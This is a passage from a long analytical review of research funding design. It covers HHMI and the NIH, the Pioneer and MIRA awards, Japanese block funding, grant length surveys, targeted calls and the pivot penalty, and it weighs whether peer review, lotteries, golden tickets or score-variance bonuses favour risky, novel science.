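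Even if the appointment caused the gain, the incentives may not be the reason, because HHMI investigators also had much larger research budgets. Azoulay and colleagues accept that these investigators published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists, but argue that papers per dollar is a poor measure if good ideas are scarce. They also argue that money is less likely to explain the changes in topic, because the measures of topic change roughly hold output constant. The keyword measure does so only partly. A larger laboratory publishes more papers on more subjects, which can lower the share of old keywords even if the original research continues as before.

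The prestige of an HHMI appointment might also have brought citations to work that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Azoulay and two other colleagues had tested this using papers that investigators wrote before HHMI appointed them. If the appointment alone attracted citations, those papers should have gained them too, but the gain was very modest. Prestige is therefore unlikely to explain most of the result.

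At least 59 of the 73 HHMI investigators had written papers with someone in the comparison group. Any benefit to those co-authors would have narrowed the measured gap, so the true effect of the awards could be larger. Investigators also got advice and collaborators from one another at HHMI's annual meetings, and the study cannot separate that benefit from the effects of the longer terms or the lenient review.

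The laboratories' trainees also differed. The 73 HHMI investigators trained 83 later winners of early-career prizes, while the 393 scientists in the comparison group trained 90. Azoulay and colleagues think it likely that talented young people inclined to explore sought out HHMI laboratories. In that case, some of the increase in exploration came from people who would have explored in other laboratories too, and a national programme on HHMI's model could not produce the same increase everywhere.

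Nintil also disputes how Azoulay and colleagues describe the R01. They contrast five years at HHMI with a typical R01 of three, although they say elsewhere that R01s run for three to five. Their figures pool grants that began over about three decades up to 2001. Nintil finds that fewer than 10 percent of R01s now run for three years or less, and that such short grants were already uncommon in 2011. This doesn't change the measured difference between the two groups, but it makes the length of a single term a less likely cause. Renewal differed more. Nintil puts the chance of renewing an R01 at about 30 percent initially, while HHMI renews more than 80 percent of appointments and supports its investigators for a median of 16 years. Many HHMI investigators also hold R01s, so the study compares HHMI money plus some NIH money with NIH money alone.

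Azoulay and colleagues do not conclude that the NIH should copy HHMI. They studied exceptional scientists, and HHMI's detailed feedback takes up elite reviewers' time. Those reviewers might do the job less well for thousands of grantees. The NIH also has to spread money across many institutions and defend its choices to Congress, which is easier when it can point to a project's merits.

### The NIH's own award for people

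In 2004 the NIH began an experiment of this kind, the Director's Pioneer Award, which gave scientists up to five years of funding based on their record and a short account of what they hoped to do. According to NIH's *Pioneer Comparison Evaluations*, researchers had complained that R01 review limited risk-taking because it required detailed plans and preliminary data. The new award was meant to start or redirect a line of research, and the NIH told applicants that it would not be renewed and that winners should then seek funding in the usual ways. Pioneers thus had freedom without HHMI's promise of a lenient renewal. They also had to take a new direction, which HHMI did not require, as the NIH pointed out in a later briefing.

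*An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Director's Pioneer Award (NDPA) Program* (Lal, Wilson and colleagues, 2012) compared the 35 winners from 2004 to 2006 with four other groups: R01 holders with similar records, randomly chosen R01 grants that cost the same in total, 39 HHMI investigators, and Pioneer finalists who did not win. The evaluation counted citations and had 94 experts rate 1,923 papers for impact and innovation.

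According to Nintil's summary, Pioneers and HHMI investigators did about equally well overall, though the experts rated the HHMI investigators' work somewhat higher. The finalists came next, followed by the matched R01 holders and then the random R01 grants. In the expert ratings, the 75th percentile of matched R01 grants was about level with the 25th percentile of Pioneer grants. Pioneers' median paper drew no more citations than that of the matched R01 holders, but a few extremely well-cited papers gave them a higher average. Pioneers also took longer to publish, as one would expect of people starting something new.

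The award looked worse per dollar than R01 grants. The Pioneers together published fewer than 300 papers, while randomly chosen R01s costing the same would have produced about twice as many, usually with more citations in total. A funder that wants as much useful work as possible would choose the R01s. The Pioneers might still appeal to a funder that wants a few outstanding results, but the evaluation did not measure highly cited papers per dollar.

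The finalists are a better comparison group than Azoulay and colleagues had, since they had nearly won. But they had slightly fewer citations than the winners before the award, and reviewers had turned down some strong scientists because their ideas continued existing work or would get funded elsewhere. The winners may therefore have had bolder plans from the start. An earlier evaluation, which Nintil also describes, found that 80 percent of unsuccessful applicants pursued their proposed research at least in part, and 24 percent pursued all of it, with other grants or no funding. For many applicants, the award determined how much of a risky project they could do, and fewer would have given up the idea entirely without it. In the same evaluation, 7 of 21 Pioneers had changed their planned research, and 6 of 21 thought their project had failed. That failure rate suggests at least some of the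 projects were risky.

### Secure funding in Japan

HHMI and the Pioneer Award give freedom to researchers who have won a competition. Japanese universities have traditionally given each professor's group a modest research allowance, about $25,000 a year, without requiring them to compete for it. Most researchers combine this block funding with competitive project grants. *Funding model and creativity in science* (Wang, Lee and Walsh, 2018) uses this mix to test whether competition makes research more conventional.

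They surveyed researchers who had published papers between 2001 and 2006, asked where the money for each project came from, and analyzed 1,399 responses. They counted a project as competitively funded if at least a quarter of its money came from outside the researchers' own institution, and about three quarters of the projects met this definition.

To measure novelty they looked at which journals each paper cited together. For any two journals i and j they calculated

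commonness = (Nᵢⱼ × N) / (Nᵢ × Nⱼ),

where Nᵢⱼ is the number of times papers that year cited the two together, Nᵢ and Nⱼ are the numbers of pairs that included each journal, and N is the number of all pairs. A value of 1 means that the combination was as common as chance would predict, and a value of 0.1 that it was ten times rarer. Papers whose rarest combinations had low values counted as novel. This rewards bringing distant subjects together, so it could miss a risky experiment within a single field, such as gene targeting.

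Wang and colleagues found that competitively funded papers were more novel than block-funded ones, contrary to their expectation. The average difference was 0.35 points on a scale with a standard deviation of about 2, but it varied with seniority. Competitively funded papers were 0.60 points more novel than block-funded ones for associate and full professors, but 0.34 points less novel for assistant professors. Among block-funded papers, those by assistant professors were more novel than those by the senior researchers.

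Women showed a similar reversal, but they led only 5 percent of the papers. The result was also no longer statistically significant when Wang and colleagues defined competitive funding differently. The difference between the seven leading universities and the rest was too small to distinguish from chance.

The junior researchers' results fit the idea that researchers with insecure jobs explore more when their funding is secure. The senior researchers' results do not support a general preference for secure funding. One possible reason is that established professors already have safe jobs, so block funding relieves few worries, while competitive grants pay for things that a small allowance cannot. However, Wang and colleagues found much the same pattern after controlling for project budgets, which counts against money as the whole explanation.

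They also tried to separate selection from treatment. They reasoned that if a project went as planned, the grant had not changed it, so any difference in novelty must reflect which projects got funded. Competitive funding was associated with about the same gain in novelty whether or not plans had changed, which suggested that grant panels chose more novel projects and that the grants did not make them more novel. For assistant professors, competitive funding was associated with lower novelty, and the gap was much larger among projects that had changed, so the grants may also have made their work more conventional after the award.

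Wang and colleagues call the assumptions behind this test "perhaps heroic", and one of them is especially doubtful. A junior researcher who expects a panel to reject an unusual idea may propose a conventional one and carry it out as planned. The funding rule would then have changed the researcher's work, but the test would count the effect as selection.

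## Effects of grant length, grant size and targeted calls

HHMI awards differ from NIH project grants in several ways, so comparing them cannot show what a longer or larger grant does by itself. Other grants don't separate length from size either, because long grants are usually large. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, looked at 222,041 grants to major American universities between 2000 and 2012. Each additional year was associated with about $500,000 more in total funding, and fewer than 1.5 percent of the grants both lasted over six years and paid under $1 million. Myers and Tham therefore asked professors about hypothetical grants, varying length and size independently.

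### What professors say they would do

Between October 2022 and March 2023, Myers and Tham emailed 131,672 people at about 150 American institutions, and 4,175 professors who did research completed the survey. They asked each professor to imagine receiving a grant to spend on any research they liked, and randomly set its amount between $100,000 and $2 million and its length between two and ten years. Respondents then chose, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make. The last two columns below show the effects of doubling the amount and doubling the length, in percentage points, converted from the paper's estimates.

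| Change in research | Chose it | Twice the length | Twice the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Larger grants favoured expanding current projects over pursuing new directions. However, funders rarely double grant length or size, and Myers and Tham estimate effects of 1 to 2 percentage points for more realistic changes of 15 to 30 percent. Only three of the ten effects in the table remain statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests: both effects on speed, and the effect of grant size on expanding ongoing projects. The shift away from new directions has a corrected p-value of 0.12, so it could be due to chance.

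That shift is also relative, because everyone had to choose exactly two changes, so more people choosing expansion meant fewer choosing something else. A professor with $2 million might start more new projects than one with $100,000 and still not choose new projects as one of the two main changes. Myers and Tham suggest that new directions need scarce inputs, such as a new postdoctoral researcher with the right skills, which makes them cheap to try but expensive to scale up. Drug companies seem to behave differently. Krieger and colleagues, whom Myers and Tham cite, found that companies with a cash windfall explored more novel molecules.

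Grant length had no measurable effect on willingness to take risks in the sample as a whole, but doubling it raised willingness by about 7 percentage points more among tenured professors than among untenured ones. Since the average effect was close to zero, the rise among tenured professors was probably about half that. The renewal model in an earlier section predicts that a longer horizon makes exploring worthwhile, but a ten-year grant does not lengthen the horizon of someone whose tenure decision is three years away. This may also explain why assistant professors in the Japanese survey did publish more novel work on secure funding, which had no end date.

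The survey answers are only statements of intention, with no money at stake, and professors may differ in what they consider a "riskier" project. Only 3.3 percent of those emailed completed the survey, though respondents resembled other professors in publications and grants, and their self-reported salaries mostly matched public records. A more serious limit is that the survey asked about one unexpected grant. A professor who still needs other grants, promotion and the approval of colleagues has little reason to change course when one funder adds two years. The response could be larger if all funders lengthened their grants together, but the survey cannot measure that.

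### What an extra year is worth

Myers and Tham also asked how much money professors would give up for more time. They assume that the value of a grant to a researcher is

v = α × A^γ × D^(1−γ),

where A is the total amount, D is the number of years, α is how much the researcher values grants in general, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on money. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both the money and the length doubles the value. If γ is 0.8, doubling the money alone multiplies the value by 2^0.8, or 1.74, while doubling the length alone multiplies it by 2^0.2, or 1.15. Such a researcher would give up about 16 percent of the money to have twice as long to spend it.

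To estimate γ, they showed each professor a short grant of a stated amount and a longer one with the amount left blank, and asked what amount would make the two equally attractive. The short grants averaged $782,000 over 3.5 years. The longer grants averaged eight years, and professors named an average of $607,000 for them, so they would give up about $175,000 for 4.5 more years. The formula fits best with γ at 0.77. At that value, someone with the average short grant would pay $57,000, or 7 percent of it, for one more year. Excluding the tenth of respondents who would give up the largest share lowers this to about $34,000, so the paper's round figure of $50,000 depends partly on a minority with strong preferences. Tham and Myers (2023) reported almost the same γ, 0.78, in slides for an earlier version that covered 3,281 scientists and social scientists.

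Researchers may place so little value on longer grants because they expect another grant when the current one ends. Their valuation also does not measure what longer grants are worth to science, since a professor has no reason to count the benefits to other laboratories.

Among the researchers surveyed, those more averse to risk cared more about a grant's length, while older researchers and those with expensive laboratories cared more about its size. A funder that offers long, modest grants to encourage boldness may therefore attract more cautious applicants. Myers and Tham conclude that grant terms probably have more effect on who applies than on what the winners do. However, they infer this from stated preferences and did not observe actual applications.

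### HHMI's seven-year terms and the NIH's MIRA awards

When HHMI lengthened its investigators' appointments from five years to seven, it said that "seven years of stable support allows them to take more risk". Tham and Myers's slides quote the Wellcome Trust (a British foundation) and the NIH making similar claims for longer grants. HHMI investigators usually have tenure or good prospects of it, so they are the group most likely to respond to the extra years. Even so, the survey estimates imply that going from five years to seven would make tenured professors only about 2 percentage points more likely to choose riskier projects.

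The comparison of HHMI with the NIH cannot settle the matter, because most of the investigators it followed began on five-year terms. A longer term at HHMI also postpones the first review, unlike the one-off grant in the survey. Nintil reports that the median length of support is 16 years. Over that time, an investigator faces three reviews under five-year terms and two under seven-year terms. Finding out whether one fewer review changes what people work on would require comparing investigators appointed before and after the switch to seven-year terms.

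In 2015, the NIH's National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS) introduced an experimental grant, the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA). Jon Lorsch, the institute's director, explained in ASCB's *MIRA at three years* that R01s make new directions hard to explore because scientists have to apply for another grant to pursue a new idea. A MIRA instead funds all of a laboratory's NIGMS-supported research for five years, compared with four for most of the institute's R01s, and applicants do not have to list specific aims, as Genes to Genomes' *Mixed feelings about MIRA* describes.

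Established researchers accept a smaller budget in exchange for MIRA's longer, more flexible funding. Myers and Tham estimate that MIRA offered funding for about 30 percent longer but cut the total by 10 to 20 percent. By their formula, the average professor would accept a cut of only about 8 percent for that much extra time. The formula leaves out the freedom to change direction, which some recipients valued. One said they were happy to accept less money for stability and flexibility, while other researchers feared that the cuts would force laboratories to lay people off. The Good Science Project adds that holders must spend at least 51 percent of their research time on the award and cannot seek other NIGMS grants, so they cannot fund a second line of work through the institute.

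A MIRA call from the NIH offers early-career researchers more money than the average NIGMS R01 for people at their stage, and applicants aren't expected to provide preliminary data. Any increase in exploration among them would therefore not show that researchers explore more when they accept less money in exchange for more time.

The published outcomes for MIRAs are favourable but do not measure exploration. In 2021, when the first MIRAs came up for renewal, NIGMS renewed 86 percent of them and 45.3 percent of R01s, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter for biologists. The rates were 94 and 48 percent for established researchers, and 72 and 33 percent for those who had first applied early in their careers. Another *Washington Update* reports that, in an initial comparison with matched R01 holders, MIRA holders published more, were cited more and applied for fewer grants elsewhere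 in the NIH.

Researchers could publish more papers by spending the time they saved on applications doing more of the same work. Matching on past records also does not resolve the selection problem that Nintil raised about HHMI. MIRA holders also have much better odds of renewal, which by itself should make exploring safer. If they explored more, the extra year would be only one of several possible causes. The keyword measures that Azoulay and colleagues used for HHMI investigators would at least show whether MIRA holders had changed topic.

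### Paying scientists to change topic

Funders can also ask for research on particular topics. The NIH does this through requests for applications, which typically set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Some of these calls are meant to encourage exploration. Thomas Insel, when he directed the National Institute of Mental Health, said the institute used them to open up neglected fields and to support high-risk science that might do badly in ordinary review.

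Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to draw scientists away from their existing work. He paired each call with every scientist who might have answered it, about 20 million pairs in all, and recorded who applied. On average, the chance that a given scientist answered a given call was about 1 in 1,800. He measured how close the call was to the scientist's earlier papers with the algorithm that finds related articles in PubMed, which gives two documents a high score when both often use the same rare terms. He then estimated

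chance of applying = F(similarity) + G(money) + δ × (expected competitors) + other features of the call.

F describes how a scientist's chance of applying changes with the call's similarity to their work, and G describes how it changes with the money on offer. Dividing the effect of similarity by the effect of money gives the extra money that would offset a fall in similarity. Attractive calls draw many applicants, so using a raw count of applicants to measure competition would make competition appear to encourage applications. Myers therefore predicted each scientist's chance of applying from the call's features and measured the competition they faced by adding up the predictions for everyone else.

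Scientists responded far more to a call's similarity to their earlier work than to the money it offered. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that scientists in the top 1 percent for similarity to a call responded about 100 times as strongly as those at the 80th percentile. A project one standard deviation less similar to a scientist's earlier work needed a fourfold increase in expected funding to be equally attractive. The working paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives this increase as $1 million a year. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), a summary of the same research for the London School of Economics, reports that scientists would expect roughly $4 million to change their work by 30 percent, which is more than any common NIH grant pays.

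One standard deviation is a modest change in research topic. Myers's online appendix gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, and lists three possible next projects spaced about one standard deviation apart. The closest is a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, the middle one is a DNA vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus, also in monkeys, and the most distant is a method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses.

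The estimate covers everything that keeps scientists on their current topics, including equipment that often costs more than $100,000 apiece, years of specialized training, and preference. It is probably too high, because the model assumes that every scientist sees every call. A virologist who never read a call about brain tumours is counted as having refused it. In practice, the NIH pays far less than a fourfold premium. Awards under targeted calls were about 8 to 22 percent larger than ordinary ones, depending on the comparison, which suggests that the calls mostly attract people already working on related topics.

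To test whether winning a targeted grant changed scientists' work, Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the call's topic, but both differences faded after four or five years. A temporary change of direction may be enough for a funder that wants a particular question tested, and Myers finds that targeted calls may more than repay their extra cost because they attract more productive scientists. They are less useful for establishing a lasting field, since the funder would have to keep paying.

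### The pivot penalty

Scientists who change topic may also expect their work to suffer. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill et al., 2025) examined 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015 and found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact the new work had. According to Academica's summary of the study, *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*, the pattern held across fields, career stages and levels of productivity and grew stronger over time. If scientists foresee this loss, part of the money in Myers's estimate compensates them for it.

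Newcomers may do worse work because they lack the skills and background knowledge of people already in the field. Or their work may be just as good but less well received because readers and reviewers don't know them. Citations reflect both quality and reception, so citation data alone cannot show that newcomers face bias. Undark's *The Many Perils of the 'Pivot Penalty'* (2025), an opinion piece by a scientist who had published outside his usual area, nevertheless treats the finding as evidence of bias.

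*Scientists face 'pivot penalty' for changing research focus* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports that researchers who moved into Covid-19 work were cited less the further they had moved, even though interest in the subject was extreme. A lack of interest in the new topic therefore does not fully explain the penalty. Weaker work or less trust in the researchers could also explain it. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (The Unjournal, 2025), which assessed an earlier draft of the study, suggests that rewards for a change of field may arrive later, or that journals' preferences may have shifted.

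*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examined how doctoral programmes treat applicants who are changing fields and have not yet done research in the new one. The programmes accepted 15 percent of applicants. After controls, an applicant making an average-sized change of field was 0.8 percentage points less likely to be admitted, a relative fall of about 5 percent. The penalty was about three quarters smaller for applicants with a recommender in the new field, though that difference was statistically significant only under the study's two alternative measures of how far apart the fields were. Admissions committees may doubt outsiders and be reassured by a recommender from the field. But they may also be right that some applicants are less prepared, and those who found a recommender in the new field may have been better prepared than the others.

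Staying with a topic is associated with greater impact in some settings and less in others. In biomedicine, *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compares researchers with themselves over time and finds that a one-standard-deviation increase in specialization goes with about 26 percent more citations per paper. In machine learning, *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) finds that researchers who kept to their earlier topics after deep learning took over around 2013 published more but had less impact. These associations suggest that the penalty for moving depends on whether the old topic is still productive and still has an audience.

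Even if the first papers after a move really are worse, the move may still be worthwhile, just as the new method in the earlier illustration started worse but came out ahead over four periods. Its value to a funder depends on whether researchers' later work in the new field recovers and how much other scientists gain from that work. Experts could rate papers without knowing who wrote them, to separate quality from reception. If newcomers' papers were rated as highly as insiders' but drew fewer citations, reception would be the more likely cause of the citation gap.

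Time and money to learn a new field would improve researchers' weak first work in it, while a collaborator already established there would do more to reduce distrust of newcomers. Few grants pay for either on its own. Myers wrote in 2019 that he knew of none whose purpose was simply to let a laboratory change its focus.

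## How proposal review favours safe projects, and attempts to correct it

Scientists who are willing to change direction still have to persuade reviewers that the new work will succeed. NIH panels prefer proposals with preliminary data, which favours work already under way. Renewal applications can use results from the earlier grant instead, but new applications have no such results. Some universities offer seed grants to help researchers gather preliminary data, and HHMI gives such data less weight. *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) mentions Leslie Vosshall, a mosquito researcher who won HHMI support with a "bold and new" proposal and no preliminary data.

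### How an average can sink a proposal

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) describe the NIH's procedure in *Choose Your Moments*. About twenty scientists sit on a panel. Two to five of them read an application closely, score it on five criteria (significance, investigator, innovation, approach and environment) and give it an overall score from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discusses the application, the assigned reviewers can revise their scores, and the other members add their own. The NIH averages the overall scores to one decimal place and multiplies the result by ten. Its institutes fund applications in order of score until the money runs out, but depart from that order about 5 percent of the time. In 2022 the NIH's institute for allergy and infectious disease set the cutoff for R01 grants at the top 12 percent, or 16 percent for new investigators.

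Suppose three reviewers score two proposals, with 9 as the best mark. The first proposal gets 9, 9 and 3, an average of 7.0. The second gets 8, 7 and 7, an average of 7.33. If the funder can afford only one, it picks the second, although two of the three reviewers rated the first more highly than anyone rated the second. If the sceptical reviewer had given the first proposal a 4 instead of a 3, the two would have tied. The average also hides disagreement, since scores of 9, 9 and 3 have the same average as three 7s.

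Averaging in this way discourages exploration only if exploratory proposals are the ones that divide reviewers.

### How reviewers score novel proposals

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues tested how reviewers respond to novelty by redesigning a competition for endocrine disease research at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals, and 142 faculty members each scored the likely impact of 15 randomly chosen proposals from 1 to 10. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals and did not discuss them with one another.

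A librarian tagged each proposal with keywords from PubMed's list. Boudreau and colleagues counted a proposal as more novel if more of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in an earlier paper. After adjusting for topic, format and the author's record, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. Most of the drop was among the most novel fifth of proposals, while among the least novel, a little more novelty raised scores. In a 2012 version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, they estimated that each standard deviation of novelty worsened a proposal's rank by 4.5 percentile points. A drop that large would move an application from the 10th percentile to between the 14th and 15th, past the 12 percent line.

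Reviewers disagreed widely about all the proposals, and novelty lowered the scores without increasing the disagreement. This is a different problem from the one in the invented example, and changing how a funder combines scores may not solve it.

The estimate for novelty is less secure than the design suggests, because nobody can assign novelty at random. It is based on the 689 scores for proposals from within the university, for which Boudreau and colleagues had data on the applicants. They also did not follow the projects, so they could not rule out that the most novel proposals really were less promising on average.

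Boudreau and colleagues randomized how close each reviewer's own research was to the proposal. The closest reviewers scored about one point lower than the most distant, probably because specialists notice more flaws. They contrast this with a study of NIH panels by Danielle Li, which found that applicants who cited a panel member's work were more likely to win a grant. NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss them as a group, so favour towards people they know may outweigh specialists' harsher scoring.

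### Selection and treatment at the European Research Council

The European Union set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to fund "high risk/high gain" research. Its grants last five years and average about €2 million. A panel first reads a short proposal and a CV, and passes a little over a fifth of applicants to a second stage. Outside specialists then review the full proposal, and about half the remaining applicants win. The panels decide for themselves how much risk to accept. One member advised applicants, "Don't be fooled by the ERC adage 'high risk, high gain'," and reminded them that feasibility counts too.

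Veugelers and colleagues studied 8,688 applications from 2007 to 2013. They could not see the proposals, so they looked at each applicant's papers from the previous five years. They scored papers for citing combinations of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to journals from distant subjects, and called the top 1 percent in each field highly novel. About 14 percent of applicants had written at least one such paper.

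Applicants with a novel paper won grants at about the same rate as everyone else, but they were more likely to have a paper in the top 1 percent by citations, which the panels strongly favoured. After adjusting for citations, number of papers, field, country and career stage, Veugelers and colleagues found that applicants with a novel paper were less likely to win. The table converts their estimates into probabilities, assuming a 10 percent chance for an applicant with neither a novel paper nor one in the top 1 percent.

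| Applicant's papers in the previous five years | Chance of a grant |
|---|---|
| Neither highly novel nor highly cited | 10% |
| Highly novel only | 7% |
| Both | 15% |
| Highly cited only | 20% |

The penalty was somewhat larger for early-career applicants than for established ones, though the difference was within the margin of error. The overall penalty was smaller when Veugelers and colleagues used a lower threshold for novelty. They measured past papers, so the panels may have disliked something else about these applicants' plans. The study was published in a journal in 2025 as *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, a title that no longer described the research as "risky".

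Veugelers and colleagues estimated the effect of winning by comparing how winners' and losers' papers changed between the five years before an application and the five years after. Winning had no clear effect on novelty overall or among established researchers. Early-career winners became more likely to write a highly novel paper than people who had lost at the second stage, but much of that gap opened because the losers wrote fewer such papers. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the losers had learned that panels don't reward risk, but chance could explain part of the fall. Highly novel papers are rare, so if panels tend to reject people who have recently written one, the rejected group will probably write fewer afterwards, whatever its members learn from rejection.

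The ERC therefore seems to have slightly disfavoured novelty when selecting researchers, without clearly making the work of those it funded more novel. But five years may be too short for a new line of research to produce papers.

### Whether scores predict results

Projects with better review scores tend to have better outcomes, which weakens the case against review. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 R01 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Among funded grants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, even after they controlled for the investigator's publications, earlier grants and institution. Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* reports that a score 10 points worse was associated with a 19 percent lower chance of a high-impact paper and a 14 percent lower chance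 of a patent.

This result is compatible with a penalty for novelty, because reviewers can be right about most proposals and still underrate the most unusual ones. It also covers only funded projects, so it cannot show what the rejected ones would have produced.

Other studies find that scores predict less. Wang (2026) reviews several in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*. One covered 6,873 grants from the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute. When a grant that led to a paper in the top tenth by citations was compared with one that did not, the first had the better score about 52 percent of the time, barely more often than chance. The institute also once used temporary stimulus money to fund 165 R01s that had missed its funding cutoff. They earned about as many citations per dollar as 458 grants that had met it, though the comparison was too imprecise to show that the two groups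 were equally good.

### Lotteries among proposals near the line

If scores separate strong proposals from weak ones but cannot rank those in the middle, a funder can fund the proposals at the top, reject those at the bottom and draw lots among the rest. The more the ranking would change with different reviewers, the wider this middle band should be. Graves and colleagues, whom Wang cites, simulated new draws of reviewers for 2,705 Australian applications. Of the 620 that had won funding, 59 percent lost in some draws, and only 9 percent of all applications won in every draw.

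Heyard and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from Swiss proposal scores and proposed a lottery among applications whose ranking is uncertain. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery in one of its schemes to award grants among applications that pass peer review. Applicants to that scheme favour the lottery by about two to one.

In the invented example, a lottery would give each proposal an even chance. It would also give applicants less reason to cut a risky experiment to win over one more reviewer, as long as the proposal could reach the band without the change. But a lottery does not favour novelty. It removes the penalty only within the band, and a proposal that every reviewer has marked down by two points may never reach it. A lottery also ignores whatever information the scores still contain.

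### Golden tickets

A golden ticket allows one reviewer to fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given each reviewer one ticket per round since 2017 in its Villum Experiment programme. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) described a similar scheme in 2023 and has proposed trials in its budget request for fiscal 2027. Reviewers would often have a proposal to use a ticket on. In one release of Swiss data, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line.

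The idea assumes that a lone supporter knows something the average score doesn't reflect. Wang tested this on 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024 by the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference that publishes each reviewer's scores. Wang supposed that the conference had accepted 10 percent more papers each year, chose the extra papers from the rejected ones by several rules, and compared how often other researchers cited them over the next two years. The table shows each rule's gain over a lottery among all the rejected papers, in citation percentile points.

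| Rule for filling the extra places | Gain over a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement in either direction | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One reviewer well above the others | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Choosing the papers with the next-highest average scores beat the lone-supporter rule by 7.75 points. Wang also compared pairs of rejected papers with the same average score, number of reviewers and year, in which only one paper had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. Across the 698 pairs with citation data, having such a reviewer made almost no difference (0.2 points, interval −2.6 to 2.8). A high single score predicted citations, but apparently only because it went with a higher average.

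These results count against golden tickets only if a lone high score is a good stand-in for a ticket. Reviewers with only one ticket may save it for a proposal they favour for reasons their scores don't show. Conference reviewers also judge finished papers, which can be published elsewhere after a rejection, whereas a rejected proposal may never become research. Wang could trace later citations for only about 70 percent of the rejected papers. Golden tickets are also meant to find rare, exceptional work, and they could do so without raising average citations. Wang concluded that the lone-supporter rule was practically equivalent to a lottery, but that depended on treating differences of up to five points as unimportant, a margin Wang set after seeing preliminary results.

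The rule also differs from a real ticket in how it treats the invented proposal with scores of 9, 9 and 3. The proposal would rank low on Wang's measure of lone support because its top two scores are equal, but either of its two supporters could have used a ticket to fund it. Ranking by average would also fund it if the funder had one more grant to give, since it was next in line.

Bloch and colleagues (2026), whose study Wang cites, interviewed and surveyed researchers funded by the Villum Experiment about how they perceived risk. Their answers cannot show whether the funded projects did better than the runners-up would have. Wang found no evaluation that compared real tickets with other ways of allocating the same awards, and suggests that researchers could use Villum's records to do one. Carson and colleagues mentioned in 2023 that Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan were running a related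 experiment on funding rules with another Danish funder, the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

### Giving weight to disagreement

A funder could instead add a bonus to a project's average score when reviewers disagree about it. Carson and colleagues tested whether scientists would want this. They showed real project abstracts, with invented scores from 30 reviewers, to 313 biomedical researchers who had held NIH grants. The researchers ranked four projects at a time. Raising a project's average score by one standard deviation made them 18 percentage points more likely to choose it. Raising the variance of its scores by one standard deviation, with the average unchanged, made them 1.8 points more likely to choose it. This preference for higher variance was stronger among researchers who worked close to the project's subject.

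In a second experiment, 250 other researchers each picked four projects out of ten and then had to give one up. The project they dropped tended to have more disagreement among its reviewers than the three they kept. When they could add a fifth project, they did not favour those with more disagreement. Tight budgets may therefore exclude projects that reviewers disagree about, and a later increase may not bring them back.

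All these choices were hypothetical, and participants saw each project's average and standard deviation, which may have suggested that they should use both. The experiments also measured only scientists' preferences, not whether the projects succeed. Applying the whole group's preferences to four sets of review scores would have changed about 5 percent of funding decisions, and applying those of the closer specialists would have changed about 10 percent.

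Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. It is 8 for a proposal scored 9, 9 and 3, and about 0.2 for one scored 8, 7 and 7. Carson and colleagues say that participants would accept a mean score 0.1 points lower for each extra point of variance. At that rate, the first proposal would count as 7.8 and the second as 7.36, so the first would win. The true rate may be lower, because the estimates behind it compare standard deviations, not points, but any rate above about 0.04 would reverse the decision.

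With a bonus this large, the funder would ignore the difference between a serious doubt and a fatal flaw. If the sceptic gave the first proposal a 1 instead of a 3, its average would fall to 6.3 but its variance would rise to 14, so its total would still be about 7.8. Carson and colleagues point out that using variance only to break ties would come close to what their participants wanted. In a simulated NIH review by Pier and colleagues, five projects at the 80th percentile had the same average, so there would be ties to break.

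It is still uncertain whether disagreement among reviewers is a sign of better research. In Wang's data, choosing papers by the variance of their scores did not clearly outperform a lottery and did worse than choosing by average score. Barnett and colleagues found no link between disagreement and citations among 227 funded biology projects, but the most divisive proposals had probably been rejected and so were missing from the sample. At ARPA-E, an American energy research agency where programme directors choose the projects, Goldstein and Kearney found that directors favoured proposals that divided reviewers, and that this did not significantly reduce short-term performance.

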